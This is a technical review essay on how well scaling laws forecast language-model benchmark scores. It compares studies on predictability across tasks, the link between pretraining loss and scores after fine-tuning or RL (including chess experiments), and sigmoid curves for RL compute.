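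They chose the 17 tasks from a list of 46, keeping a task only if at least one of their models with 154 million parameters beat guessing by 10 points. That rule excluded MMLU. When they averaged all 46 tasks, their forecast still missed by less than 3%, but this result is weaker than it seems. A model that guesses on a four-option test gets about 75% of the questions wrong whatever its size, so a forecast for such a task can be accurate even though there is no trend to predict.

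Gadre and colleagues ranked nine of their larger models by predicted average error, and the ranking had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the true order. Forecasts of the average may therefore be good enough for choosing between two training recipes. Predicting when models will pass a particular test requires single-task forecasts, and theirs missed by between 2% and 82%.

### Six patterns in 46 tasks

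In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) used the same published results to plot each of the 46 tasks separately, and sorted the curves into six patterns.

| Pattern | What happens to the score as the loss falls |
|---|---|
| Predictable | It rises along a straight line once the loss is transformed, for example by taking its exponential |
| Inverse | It gets worse |
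| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction, for example rising and then falling |
| Noisy | It improves, but with a wide scatter |
| Trendless | It shows no clear direction |
| Breakthrough | It follows an S-shaped curve, with a steep rise that is hard to foresee from the flat part |

Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) were predictable, and the other 28 fell into the remaining five patterns. Lourie, Hu and Cho stress that the setup was typical, since the training texts, validation texts and benchmarks were all in common use.

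The 39% figure depends on the list of tasks. The models were also small, with 95 of the 104 below half a billion parameters. Tasks too hard for such models look trendless or noisy, even if larger models would produce a clean curve. Some of the clean curves might also bend at larger sizes. Lourie, Hu and Cho sorted the tasks by the shape of the curve through existing data. As with loss, this is weaker evidence than a successful forecast. Deciding whether a trend is noisy or predictable also takes some judgement.

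Their result is consistent with the accurate averages, because an average can be smooth even when some of the tasks in it are unpredictable. Gadre and colleagues averaged 17 tasks on which models beat guessing. One was CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and Lourie, Hu and Cho classed its curve in those same results as nonmonotonic. Selecting tasks this way therefore does not guarantee that each one is predictable.

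### What one pair of models can show

A participant in an older online exchange about forecasting reached a more pessimistic conclusion from much less data. They looked at three models in DeepMind's Gopher family, with 400 million, 7 billion and 280 billion parameters, and asked whether the tasks that improved most between the first two models also improved most between the last two. The correlation was about zero. If this result held generally, a task's past improvement would not help forecasters predict its next improvement.

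Another participant replied that comparing a single pair of models hides the trend, because scores are noisy, vary with the random seed and compress differences near 0% and 100%. This participant recommended plotting many models over several orders of magnitude instead. The first participant repeated the analysis with logits, ln(p/(1−p)), which stretch out the ends of the scale, and again found no correlation. He added that if the scores were mostly noise, the correlation should be negative.

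A simple calculation shows how both could be right. Suppose each task improves at its own rate, which is the same in both steps and has variance s² across tasks, and every score has independent noise with variance n². If the middle model happens to score too low on a task, the first gain looks too small and the second too large, which lowers the correlation. The expected correlation is (s² − n²)/(s² + 2n²), which is 1 without noise, −0.5 with only noise, and zero when the noise variance equals the variance in rates. A correlation of zero could therefore hide a real trend that more models and longer tests would reveal, or it could mean that tasks improve at unrelated rates in the two steps. Three models are too few to tell which is true. In the same exchange, one participant thought the results of Google's PaLM models showed a positive correlation.

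The 39% result is much harder to dismiss in this way, because each of its curves comes from many models with a wide range of losses.

### Validation text and test format

The shape of a curve also depends on choices unrelated to the model. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, measuring loss on both held-out C4 text and code in 100 programming languages.

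On HellaSwag, the two groups of models fell on the same curve when loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on code, the models trained on C4 seemed much better, scoring higher even at a worse loss. On CoQA, which asks a series of questions about a passage, RedPajama seemed the better training text when loss was measured on C4, but C4 seemed better when it was measured on code.

Both plots used the same models and scores, and only the horizontal axis differed. The likely reason is that the C4 text had been filtered for English and contained very little code, so a model trained on it predicts code badly, however good it is at other things. A RedPajama model with the same loss on code is therefore a weaker model, which makes C4 look like the better training text. A developer who compares training texts at equal loss can find either one better, depending on which text is used to measure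 the loss. Comparing scores at equal compute avoids this problem but no longer uses loss as a common scale.

Lourie, Hu and Cho then checked whether the curves of Gadre and colleagues reappeared in a second set of models. They measured the C4 loss of 200 checkpoints from DataDecide, a public collection of models trained on many different texts. The checkpoints had between 20 million and 1 billion parameters. Of the ten tasks in both studies, three behaved differently.

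| Task | Gadre and colleagues' models | DataDecide models |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Score rises with falling loss | Also rises, but with a different shape and amount of noise |
| CommonsenseQA | Nonmonotonic | Clean, predictable curve |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | A trend appears | No trend |

The BoolQ difference is the easiest to explain. Lourie, Hu and Cho attribute the missing trend to the DataDecide models, whose losses cover too narrow a range to show it. At least one irregular curve thus came from the study's design rather than the task. The CommonsenseQA comparison is flawed because Gadre and colleagues used a version with fewer answer options. The two studies also differed in model architecture, prompt wording, the number of worked examples, and whether the model chose from a list or filled in a blank.

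Another task, SocialIQA, had an incorrect answer key in the software Gadre and colleagues used for at least some of their runs, so Lourie, Hu and Cho left it out of their analysis. An error like that can make better models score worse, which would look like inverse scaling.

These cases weaken the claim that most tasks are unpredictable by nature, but they give forecasters more reason for caution. Two groups that report a curve for "CommonsenseQA" may have run different tests, so a forecaster who applies one group's curve to another group's model may get the direction wrong as well as the slope. Lourie, Hu and Cho limit their conclusion to "current practice" and expect that better measurement could make the curves more reliable. They also note that the two projects may share biases they missed.

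### Predicting scores directly from compute

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argued that the route through loss was part of the problem. At Apple, they trained base models of up to 17 billion parameters on one mixture of web text (75%), code (15%) and mathematical problems (10%). They gave every model in the main experiment 20 training tokens per parameter. With that ratio fixed, the amount of compute determines both the size of the model and the amount of text, so a formula in compute alone can describe the whole series:

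−ln(Q) = A/C^α

Q is the accuracy, C is the training compute, and A and α are constants fitted for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, Krajewski and colleagues first rescaled the accuracy so that random guessing scores zero. They chose the formula because it fitted the data and offer no theory for it. The ten-step example above has the same form, with compute in place of model size. In that example, the loss per step halves with every tenfold increase, which corresponds to an α of 0.30.

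They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. It was smallest on SciQ, a set of science questions, at 0.5 points, and largest on the math problems of GSM8K, at 5.6 points. On HumanEval, the programming benchmark from the GPT-4 forecast, it was 1.7 points. A more flexible formula that allows one bend in the curve had a larger average error, 2.5 points, but was more accurate on six of the 12 benchmarks, so it is unclear from these data which shape is right.

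In a separate comparison, Krajewski and colleagues tested the direct formula against two methods that first predict loss and then convert it to a score. The direct formula missed by 1.5 points on average, while the two-stage methods missed by 4.4 and 4.7. They attribute the difference to errors in the predicted loss, which become larger errors in the predicted score. A second formula, with separate terms for parameters and training tokens, covers models with other ratios of the two and missed by 1.8 points on runs held out from the fit. They also fitted the chance that at least one of k attempts at a HumanEval problem succeeds, and missed by 2.8 points.

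Several choices made Krajewski and colleagues' curves tidier than those in the 39% study. They used 12 popular benchmarks on which their models could do well, and they trained all the models with the same carefully tuned recipe. In the extrapolation test, they also dropped every run that scored within five points of guessing because those runs were too noisy. This removes the flat part of the curve, where Lourie, Hu and Cho found much of the trouble. Krajewski and colleagues say that reliable extrapolation begins only above a compute threshold that varies by task, and that scores on benchmarks made of many dissimilar parts can still jump or reverse. The two studies are therefore compatible. Scores on many well-known tests follow a smooth curve once a model has started to solve them, but forecasters can't tell from the curve when that will happen.

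The mixture of training text matters as much for benchmark scores as it did for loss. When Krajewski and colleagues trained another series of models on C4 alone, eight benchmarks still gave clean curves, but the models did no better than guessing on code and mathematics. A forecaster using only these models, even the ones trained with the most compute, would have missed the gains that came from adding code and math to the mixture.

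Their formula also assumes a maximum score of 100%, though they give a modified version for benchmarks with mistakes in the answer key. They give the average error of their forecasts but not calibrated error ranges.

### Using more than the average loss

All three researchers from the 39% study also worked on a reply to it, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which uses a small neural network to predict the curves instead of one formula for every task. The network was trained on 144 DataDecide runs, each tested repeatedly on 66 tasks. It takes a new run's scores during the first 20% of training, along with the loss on each of 256,000 separate tokens, and predicts the scores for the rest of the run.

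The network's predictions were off by 1.99 points on average, against 3.56 for logistic scaling laws, which fit one S-shaped curve in the average loss for each task. Hu and colleagues gave the logistic laws an advantage by supplying the true future loss instead of making them predict it, but only the network had the new run's early scores. About 90% of the improvement came from replacing the formula with a network that uses those early scores. The token losses accounted for the other 10%, and the average loss added nothing.

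Part of the improvement therefore comes from seeing the start of the run. The improvement also varied by benchmark. On HellaSwag, the network missed by 0.5 points and the logistic law by 4.0. On BoolQ, the network missed by 5.3 points, only somewhat better than the 7.0 from always predicting the task's average score in the training data. On MMLU, the logistic law missed by 3.6 points, barely better than the 3.9 from that constant guess.

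Both methods were less accurate on unfamiliar models, but the logistic laws worsened more, with errors about four times as large on models from other families as on new random seeds of familiar ones. The network correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic laws. The network also predicts a range meant to contain the true score 80% of the time, and the range contained it 77.6% of the time.

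The network can predict a score only after a fifth of the model's training run is complete. So far, Hu and colleagues have tested it only on classification tasks.

The token-level losses helped because averaging them discards information. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) likewise found that models with the same validation loss can perform differently on the same tasks. It proposes weighting each token's loss according to how much it reveals about the ability in question.

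Small models all fail some tasks, which leaves forecasters with no useful early scores. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how well a model predicts each next token of a solution written by an expert, which may be a person or a stronger model. A model that could not solve the problem may still give high probability to the crucial step once it has read the steps before it.

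One study combines ten measurements of each token, such as the rank of the expert's choice among the model's predictions, with eight ways of weighting the tokens, giving 80 possible proxy metrics. In one test, models with just 4 million parameters ranked 25 training texts by how well a model with 1 billion parameters would do after training on each. The best proxy got more than 85% of the pairs in the right order, using about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute. To match that accuracy by running the benchmarks directly, a developer would have needed small models with more than a tenth of the larger model's compute.

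Patel and colleagues also used the proxy metrics to forecast a single model's scores during pretraining. They took checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, up to step 80,000 and predicted its scores at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. Across ten multiple-choice benchmarks, the typical error (root mean squared) was 2.4 points for the proxies, 5.9 for a fit on loss and 5.5 for a fit on compute. The proxies were the most accurate on only five of the ten. On OpenBookQA their error was 6.9 points, while the compute fit was almost exact.

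Those benchmarks were easier than the tasks that motivated the work. On six hard reasoning benchmarks, including competition mathematics and graduate-level science, Patel and colleagues extrapolated the proxy over a roughly fourfold increase in compute, with an average error of 3% of its range. They did not test whether the extrapolated proxy predicts scores on hard tasks. The best proxy also differs between tasks, and all their evidence on extrapolation comes from one model at one size.

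The replies show that better methods can halve the error, but they extrapolate only a short way. The forecasts of Krajewski and colleagues reach 6.7 times the fitted compute, those of Hu and colleagues cover the last four-fifths of a run, and the longest, those of Gadre and colleagues and of Patel and colleagues, reach about 20 times the fitted compute. The compute gap between the small runs on which researchers usually fit their curves and a new generation of models can be far larger.

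### Equal loss and equal ability

A weaker kind of regularity holds more widely. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, asked what determines the relation between a model's loss on ordinary text and its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Using more than 6,000 checkpoints, they changed one part of the training at a time and checked whether the new models stayed on the old curve. The curves all had roughly the same form:

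task loss = K·(text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the irreducible losses on the text and on the task, and K and κ are fitted constants.

Changing the training text moved the models to a clearly different curve. Even removing duplicate documents from the Pile, a text collection, shifted the curve slightly. Changing the model size, context length (how much text the model can take in at once), optimizer settings or architecture (from the standard transformer to Mamba) made little or no difference. The tokenizer generally mattered little, although one group of published models strayed from the curve for reasons that Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not establish. They conclude that two models trained on the same data to a similar loss will perform about equally on benchmarks.

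They measured performance as loss on the correct answers, not as a benchmark score. On ARC Challenge, their Mamba models never did better than guessing, yet their loss on the correct answers followed the curve as closely as anywhere else. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) helps connect this loss to scores. It plotted error rates against loss on the correct answers and found that models trained on different texts fell on roughly one trend. When it plotted error rates against training loss instead, each training text had its own trend. This suggests that training data affects the score mainly by changing the loss on the correct answers. But the paper reports difficulty fitting a formula to the shared trend and warns that the trend may break down at high losses.

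In their study of tuning in small models, Lourie and colleagues call the regularity the "perplexity-capability correspondence" and hold that it applies even to abilities that nobody could have predicted. It can apply to such abilities because it relates models to each other and does not specify what score a given loss will produce. On MMLU, for instance, Du and colleagues' models scored about the same at equal loss, but the results of models still scoring at chance did not indicate what scores would come later.

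An engineer can use the correspondence to choose between designs by loss alone, but only for tasks where scores improve as loss falls. On a task with inverse scaling, the correspondence would still hold, but the design with the lower loss would score worse.

It also holds only on average. On the tasks that Lourie, Hu and Cho classed as noisy, scores scatter widely around the trend even when the loss is known. Similarly, in the random-seed experiments described above, runs with nearly the same pretraining loss split into separate groups on MMLU. Even a forecaster who knew the next model's exact loss, and that its training text would not change, would have to allow for this spread.

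## Does lower pretraining loss still mean higher scores after post-training?

Nearly all the scores compared so far come from base models. People mostly use models that have also gone through post-training, and two studies had opposite results on whether lower pretraining loss still means better performance after it. In one, among 50 language models of the same size, those with lower loss usually did worse after fine-tuning. In the other, ranking chess models of different sizes by loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by performance after RL.

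### Fifty models of the same size

In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each. The variants differed in their training objective, mixture of text sources and learning rate. The researchers also trained some variants only on documents of a certain length, or on documents labelled with their source.

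Zeng and colleagues then used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train every variant on commonsense reasoning, questions with a retrieved document, and factual questions answered from memory. For each of the 1,225 possible pairs of variants, they checked whether a measurement taken before fine-tuning predicted which model would be better afterward.

| Measurement before fine-tuning | Commonsense | With a document | From memory |
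|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on filling gaps in a text | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Few-shot score on questions with a document | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Learned predictor | 75% | 73% | 75% |

A few-shot score is a base model's accuracy when the prompt includes a few solved examples, five in this case. Not every few-shot score helped predict which model would do better after post-training. For questions that test factual recall, choosing the model with the higher few-shot score was wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing, even when predicting results on that same task.

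The learned predictor combines five measurements. Zeng and colleagues trained it on pairs from 30 of the variants and tested it on pairs from the other 20, where it was still wrong on about a quarter of pairs. It did little better than guessing on pairs that ended with nearly equal scores, but was right about 90% of the time on the 20% of pairs with the widest gaps.

Among these models, the one with higher ordinary perplexity tended to score better after post-training. Picking the higher-perplexity model from a pair would have been right 62% to 67% of the time. The usual rule of picking the lower-perplexity model also became less accurate as the gap between the two models widened, so it was wrong most often when the choice mattered most.

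### Did the training objectives bias the test?

Ordinary perplexity measures next-token prediction, but some of the 50 variants were trained instead on span corruption, in which the model fills gaps in a passage using the text on both sides, and others on mixtures of objectives. A model trained to fill gaps will do worse at next-token prediction, but earlier work had found that this training helps with later fine-tuning. One of the two variants with the top commonsense score, 75.3%, was trained only on span corruption and had the worst ordinary perplexity of all 50.

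According to the published configurations, 1,025 of the 1,225 pairs compare models with different objectives. The main result therefore mostly concerns a comparison that few developers need to make, since next-token prediction is the dominant objective.

This bias does not explain everything. The published results include two groups of five variants that share their data and objective and differ only in learning rate. Both objectives are mixtures that include next-token prediction. In both groups, the commonsense score rose from about 70% at the lowest learning rate to between 73% and 74% at the highest, while perplexity got about 3% worse. In nearly every pair, the model with better perplexity had the lower commonsense score.

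Changing the data mixture had a similar effect. A next-token model trained only on Common Crawl, a broad collection of web pages, had about 8% worse perplexity than one trained on the default mixture at the same learning rate, yet it scored slightly higher on commonsense questions. Zeng and colleagues measured perplexity on the Pile, which contains a lot of code and academic text, so a model trained only on web pages was at a disadvantage.

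The perplexities of 48 of the variants are also within 10% of one another, a difference in loss of at most about 0.09. In the worked case, a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about that much. Over such a narrow range, other factors that affect fine-tuning can easily outweigh the difference in loss.

### A joint law for chess

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, varied scale instead. They chose chess because small models can learn it, a program can check every move, and the runs take little enough compute to repeat many times. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, so pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts the next part of a move. SFT then taught the models to write out possible continuations before answering. In the RL stage, the models solved puzzles and got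 a reward only if every move was right.

They ran RL from 36 pretrained checkpoints at four sizes, between 20 million and 680 million parameters, all with the same game records and training recipe. Their law for the score after RL is:

R = f(loss) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is pass@1, the chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt. N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C_RL is the compute used for RL. C_ref is a reference amount fixed at 10^20 FLOP. When C_RL equals C_ref, the second term is zero and the score is f(loss). Each tenfold increase in RL compute adds g to the score. The straight line approximates the middle of the S-shaped curve that other researchers have fitted to gains from RL.

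The fitted f is about 0.03 + 130 × exp(−12.9 × loss). Shen and colleagues also fitted a curve to the scores before RL, and together the curves show how much a small difference in loss can affect scores.

| Pretraining loss | Score before RL | Score after 10^20 FLOP of RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 6% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 10% | 24% |
| 0.45 | 17% | 43% |

The term g depends mostly on the amount of pretraining data. Shen and colleagues refitted the law several times, leaving out a different model size each time. In these fits, ten times as many pretraining tokens raised the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute by 1.6 to 1.9 points, while ten times as many parameters raised it by 0.4 to 1.4 points. A model with more pretraining therefore started RL at a higher score and improved faster.

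The rank correlation between low pretraining loss and high pass@1 rose from 0.93 at 10^16 FLOP of RL to 0.99 at 10^20. A curve in loss explained 70% of the variance in scores before RL and 98% at the reference level of RL compute. Some of that difference may be noise in the scores before RL, because the scores after RL come from a line fitted through many evaluations of each run.

Shen and colleagues tested the law on runs they had left out of the fit. The typical error was 1.0 point when they used a run's true pretraining loss, and 1.9 points when they also predicted the loss, using the Hoffmann formula refitted to chess. Prediction was harder when they left out every run of one size. The error was between 1.3 and 1.7 points for the three smaller sizes. It rose to 4.8 points for the 680-million-parameter models, the case that resembles forecasting, though these models are only 3.4 times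 larger than the next size down.

### Saturation and the check in mathematics

The law holds only while a model has room to improve. On the easiest puzzles, the 200- and 680-million-parameter models soon came close to their maximum scores, so more RL compute added little. These models had the most pretraining, yet their estimated g was low, whereas on harder puzzles more pretraining went with a higher g. Shen and colleagues therefore fitted the law to puzzles of intermediate difficulty and describe it as a local trend. The law also can't hold indefinitely, because a straight line in log compute would eventually pass 100%.

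To see whether the pattern extended beyond chess, the researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from web text about mathematics. They took 14 checkpoints, starting at 10 billion tokens, and gave each the same SFT and RL on math problems. Checkpoints with lower loss scored higher after RL, and this relationship tightened as RL compute grew. The gain from RL also rose almost linearly with the logarithm of pretraining tokens.

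This is encouraging but weak support, because all 14 checkpoints come from one run, in which loss and token count change together. Any quantity that improves steadily during pretraining would have ranked the checkpoints equally well.

### Why more attempts gave a different picture

RL quickly raised pass@16, the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, for the 20-million-parameter model. For the larger models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat, and in some runs it fell slightly. Spending the same compute on more pretraining often raised pass@16 more than RL did.

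This can happen on a test of just two puzzles. Suppose a model solves the first with probability 0.30 per attempt and the second with probability 0.02. Its average pass@1 is 16% and its average pass@16 is 64%. RL then raises the first probability to 0.80 and lowers the second to 0.005. Pass@1 rises to 40%, but pass@16 drops to 54%, because sixteen attempts were already almost certain to solve the first puzzle and now rarely solve the second.

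Shen and colleagues found something similar when they compared the probabilities their models gave each legal move before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's three most probable. On harder puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already ranked highly.

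Pretraining loss predicted scores better after RL than before it. This may be because loss tracks the range of answers a model can reach in many attempts, and RL turns part of that range into correct first attempts. Consistent with this, a curve based on pretraining loss explained 89% of the variance in pass@16 after SFT, compared with 77% for pass@1. Shen and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

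### Does RL sharpen old abilities or add new ones?

These results bear on a dispute over what RL contributes. Shen and colleagues describe three positions. Yue and colleagues (2025) argue that RL mainly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. They found that base models match or beat their RL-trained versions when both get many attempts. Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that RL combines existing skills into new ones. Sun and colleagues (2025) report sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others.

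If RL only sharpens abilities the base model already has, a forecaster with access to that model can estimate the upper limit on its score after RL in advance, by measuring its success over many attempts. No measurement of the base model gives such a limit if RL adds abilities.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, found that the answer depends on whether SFT comes before RL. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens of math-heavy text and post-trained its checkpoints in several ways. RL after SFT raised pass@1 on GSM8K but slightly lowered pass@32, a pattern called sharpening. RL applied directly to the base model raised both. The researchers suspect that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same problems, so it had less left to discover through RL.

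Some of the gain from direct RL in their comparison may come from learning the task format. The base models could not follow instructions reliably, so they needed eight solved examples in the prompt, while the trained models answered without any. SFT also raised pass@32 a great deal before RL began, which left less room for RL to raise it further.

A language model gives nearly every possible answer some probability, so an ability is "new" only if its old probability was negligible, and part of the dispute is about what counts as negligible. Shen and colleagues call a move buried if its probability is below 5%, but a move with a probability of 4% will turn up at least once in 16 attempts about half the time. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand turns up in 32 attempts only 3% of the time, so if RL made it common, pass@32 would rise and the result would count as an expansion.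 With several thousand attempts, the same answer would turn up in the base model too, and the change would count as sharpening.

Whether a model succeeds at least once in many attempts (pass@k) may be a useful predictor of its performance after RL. Bansal and colleagues found that base checkpoints with higher pass@k generally had higher pass@k after RL. This pattern may look more consistent than it is, because RL failed with some random seeds on the earliest checkpoints and they reported only the runs that improved. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026), a paper on pretraining robot controllers, cites work in which pass@k with a large k predicted results after RL better than the score after SFT did. It also cites cases in which the model that was stronger after SFT ended up weaker after the same RL.

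### Scale against data and recipe

| | Zeng and colleagues | Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | Model size, number of tokens | Training text, recipe |
| Varied | Objective, text mixture, learning rate | Model size, number of tokens, RL compute |
| Post-training | SFT | SFT, then RL |
| Pairs that loss ranks correctly | 33–38% | Roughly 88–96% |

The last figure is a conversion of the rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.99, assuming that losses and scores are roughly normally distributed.

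The table suggests that loss ranks models well when they differ in scale but share their data and recipe, and that it fails when models of the same size differ in data or objective. This is consistent with the previous section, which described how loss corresponds to ability in base models when the data is fixed.

Bansal and colleagues come closest to varying both in one experiment. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model, a 4-billion-parameter model on the same text, and a second 1-billion-parameter model with 10 billion extra tokens of math-heavy text. The larger model scored higher than the first on MATH, a set of competition problems, both before and after RL, but it gained no more from RL. The extra math text substantially increased the gain from RL. Bansal and colleagues did not check whether the models' losses would have predicted these results.

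How well loss predicts scores also depends on how much the models differ in scale. Suppose changes of data and recipe move the score by two points in either direction at a given loss, while a hundredfold increase in scale adds 30 points. Loss will then rank models of very different scales almost perfectly but be nearly useless for ranking models of the same size. This would explain accuracy close to 50%, but not 33%. For accuracy to fall below chance, the changes that raise the loss must also tend to improve the fine-tuned model, as span corruption and higher learning rates did in Zeng and colleagues' experiments.

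The learning-rate result means the reconciliation has to cover the whole training recipe, not just data and objective. It is still partly conjecture, because the two studies used different domains and post-training. Nobody has yet trained models with a range of sizes and data mixtures, given them all the same RL, and compared the effects of size and mixture.

### Pretraining for too long

More pretraining can improve a base model but make it perform worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints from the pretraining run of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each on example dialogues. The base model kept improving throughout pretraining. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on a test of instruction following than the one trained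 on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on science questions. Its overall performance fell to the level of a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

Springer and colleagues attribute this to models becoming more sensitive to parameter changes as pretraining continues. They trained small models, of 15 to 90 million parameters, on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens and then added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. More pretraining helps until the model's sensitivity grows faster than the model improves. A lower learning rate in fine-tuning can limit the damage, but the model then learns less of the new task.

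The OLMo evidence has a confound. Springer and colleagues took the checkpoints from a single run with a falling learning rate, so each checkpoint had a different learning rate. Their small models avoid this because each had its own complete schedule. The decline did not appear in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at up to 3 trillion tokens, but that model may not have reached the point where the decline begins. It was trained on up to about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for the smaller OLMo model and about 20 under the rule from Hoffmann and colleagues.

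Springer and colleagues did not test RL, which may lower scores less. Bansal and colleagues found that SFT lowered scores on general benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points, while RL applied directly to the base model left them almost unchanged. In chess, Shen and colleagues found that checkpoints with more pretraining stayed ahead after SFT at every size. Overtraining is therefore a reason to test several checkpoints before fine-tuning, but an effect of 2% or 3% is too small to invalidate a forecast that spans a large increase in compute.

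### From chess models to frontier models

A rank correlation of 0.99 describes only order. It would be the same whether the best chess model solved 45% of the puzzles or 90%, so forecasting the score itself also requires the curve f. Like the forecasts for base models, f depends on the irreducible loss, which Shen and colleagues estimate at 0.412 ± 0.009 for chess. At 0.412, f gives a maximum score of about 68% at the reference level of RL compute, and the uncertainty in the irreducible loss alone gives a range of 61% to 76%.

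Chess is also an unusually favourable case for predicting scores from loss. Every token in the pretraining text is part of a chess move, so the average loss measures the skill that the puzzles test, which is not true of the average over general text. The check in mathematics doesn't show whether the result holds for general text, because its pretraining text was mostly about mathematics.

The 36 runs shared one text collection and one post-training recipe. Companies usually change both from one model to the next, and rival companies' models differ in both, so comparisons between frontier models are more like the ones Zeng and colleagues made. Frontier models are also much larger. GPT-3, released in 2020, had more than 250 times as many parameters as the largest chess model in the RL experiments.

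The chess law also implies that pretraining loss reflects a shrinking share of training as total compute grows. When Shen and colleagues used the law to find the best division of compute between pretraining and RL, RL's share rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. A forecaster who has only the pretraining curve can't tell how much the RL compute will improve the model.

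## Can the gains from more reinforcement learning be forecast?

A forecaster therefore needs a second curve, for score against RL compute. The chess study used a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which can hold only until the score nears its limit. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve that levels off and checked whether the early part of an RL run predicts the rest.

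### A curve with a ceiling

The experiments by Khatri and colleagues took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour). Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 math problems, after SFT on worked solutions. An automatic checker rewarded correct answers and penalised wrong ones. The researchers held back 1,000 problems from the same set, and the model attempted each of them 16 times after every 100 training steps. The pass rate is the share of correct attempts, so it estimates pass@1. This is in-distribution validation because the test problems come from the same source as the training problems.

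Their formula for the pass rate after C GPU-hours is:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before RL. A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches as compute grows, so A − R₀ is the total gain available. C_mid is the compute needed for half of that gain. B sets how steeply the curve climbs. Going from 20% to 80% of the gain takes 16^(1/B) times as much compute, which is 16 times as much if B is 1 and 4 times as much if B is 2. The formula applies to one model and one set of training problems.

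When C is many times larger than C_mid, the formula is close to A − D/C^B, where D is a constant. This is the pretraining law with the sign of the power-law term reversed and a ceiling, A, in place of the irreducible loss. Khatri and colleagues also fitted this simpler power law directly, but it extrapolated badly. When they fitted it to their longest run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, the estimated ceiling was 100%. When the fit started at 5,000 hours, the estimate was 74%. The S-shaped curve gave 64.5% both times, and the run levelled off near 65%.

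### How much was left to predict

For that longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. The later measurements fell close to the extended curve. The same was true of Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model from Meta, and of shorter runs where they fitted the curve to 8,000 GPU-hours and checked it at 16,000. For comparison, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, on a different type of processor, to train its reasoning model R1-Zero.

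The published constants also show how far along each run was when the fit ended.

| Run | End of fit (GPU-hours) | Share of total gain by then | End of check (GPU-hours) | Share of total gain by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, standard batch | 8,000 | 90% | 16,000 | 97% |
| 8 billion parameters, large batch | 50,000 | 93% | 100,000 | 98% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 16,000 | 90% | 45,000 | 98% |

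Each run had made about nine-tenths of its gain before the forecast began. In the longest run, the fitted curve rises by at most three points between 50,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours, so a forecast of no change in the pass rate would have been nearly right. The check therefore shows that a run that has begun to flatten keeps flattening as the formula predicts. Forecasting the final pass rate from the first 5,000 GPU-hours, when the model had made about a fifth of its gain, would have been a much harder test.

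Khatri and colleagues also trained the same recipe three times. The fitted ceiling, A, varied by at most 0.015 in either direction, so they treat 0.02 as its margin of error. That margin covers random variation between runs but not the error from fitting too early or choosing the wrong formula. A wrong formula can miss by 10 to 35 points, as in the power-law fits above.

### Two curves through the same points

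The early part of an RL run may not determine the ceiling. In an invented example, a model starts RL with a pass rate of 0.20. One fitted curve has A = 0.60, B = 1 and C_mid = 2,000, and another has A = 0.70, B = 0.71 and C_mid = 3,550.

| GPU-hours | Pass rate, first curve | Pass rate, second curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4,000 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| 8,000 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 16,000 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
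| 32,000 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 128,000 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| No limit | 0.60 | 0.70 |

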